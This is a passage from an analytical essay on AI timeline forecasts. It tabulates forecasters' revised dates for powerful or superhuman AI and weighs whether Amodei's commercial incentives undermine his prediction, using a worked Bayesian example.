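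| Forecaster | Threshold | Latest forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (November 2026) | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) | Later, with no single figure for the group |
| Greenblatt | Fully automated AI research | 26% by the end of 2028 (April 2026) | About 15% |
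| Greenblatt | Powerful AI | 25% by early 2029, 50% by early 2034 (January 2026) | 6% by early 2027 (November 2025) |
| Mowshowitz | Powerful AI | Under 10% by the end of 2027 (January 2026) | None |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 (May 2026) | Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 (September 2025) |
| Pachocki | Automated AI research | Goal of March 2028 (late 2025) | None |
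| Altman and Hassabis | AGI | Within five years (by April 2025) | None |

Cotra has moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt reported in April that she gave even odds to AI matching human researchers' value in AI research by early 2030. In November Cotra wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She presented this as an implication of the trend, not as her own best guess.

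Nearly all the revisions during 2026 were towards earlier dates. This supports Amodei somewhat, but the forecasters read the same reports and one another's posts, so their revisions are not independent confirmations.

### Whether Amodei's interest in the forecast discredits it

Critics object that Amodei sells what he predicts. If powerful AI is a year or two away, investors should buy shares in the few companies that might build it, customers should sign up before their competitors do, and engineers should join now. On this view, even his warnings help Anthropic, because a product that could overthrow governments must be very powerful. Kahn similarly called the January essay partly a marketing message. The incentive to make such forecasts was stronger than usual in autumn 2026. FutureSearch (2026) noted in mid-October that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares on the Nasdaq before Thanksgiving.

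Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, a critic of the AI companies, who writes that they predict superhuman minds within years yet suggest that this leaves enough time to make them safe by trial and error. A date like Amodei's suits that message because it is soon enough to make the company seem important but too far off to force it to stop.

Amodei's early views are better evidence that he sincerely believes in scaling than that he is right about 2027. He wrote his hypothesis about scaling in 2017, before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his view of AI to sell its products. But as he described it to Patel, that document was about what makes AI improve and included no forecast of when AI would surpass people.

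He has also asked governments to regulate his industry, which most companies try to avoid. A cynic would answer that rules can favour a company that already follows them, and that his proposed limits on chip sales to China would hold back Chinese competitors. His September call to slow down is harder to explain as salesmanship, because investors in a company about to sell shares do not usually want to hear that it should improve its products more slowly. Karpf replied that Anthropic was winning the race, and that the leader loses least from a slowdown. Most of Amodei's plan would also bind Anthropic only if its competitors agreed. But more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies also called for an international effort to manage the speed of development, in a statement listed in Wiblin's episode.

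Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in a filing that its progress "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show that the company considers the acceleration certain.

A prediction is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to make it. Suppose a reader gives powerful AI by January 2028 a 20% chance. If Amodei would predict it 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, his prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. The same prediction should raise it to 53% if it came from someone who would also make it 90% of the time when it was true, but only 20% of the time when it was false. The estimate rises in both cases,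 so a reader who lowers his because a chief executive sounds excited is making a mistake.

The AI Futures Project is a useful check on Amodei's forecast because its interests differ from his. It has no AI models to sell and wants companies to pause or slow down, but in November it arrived at much the same date as he did. It might gain attention from alarming predictions, but it had published later dates when the evidence pointed that way. Its evidence is less independent than its motives, because the staff surveys, automation index and capability scores behind its November forecast all came from Anthropic.
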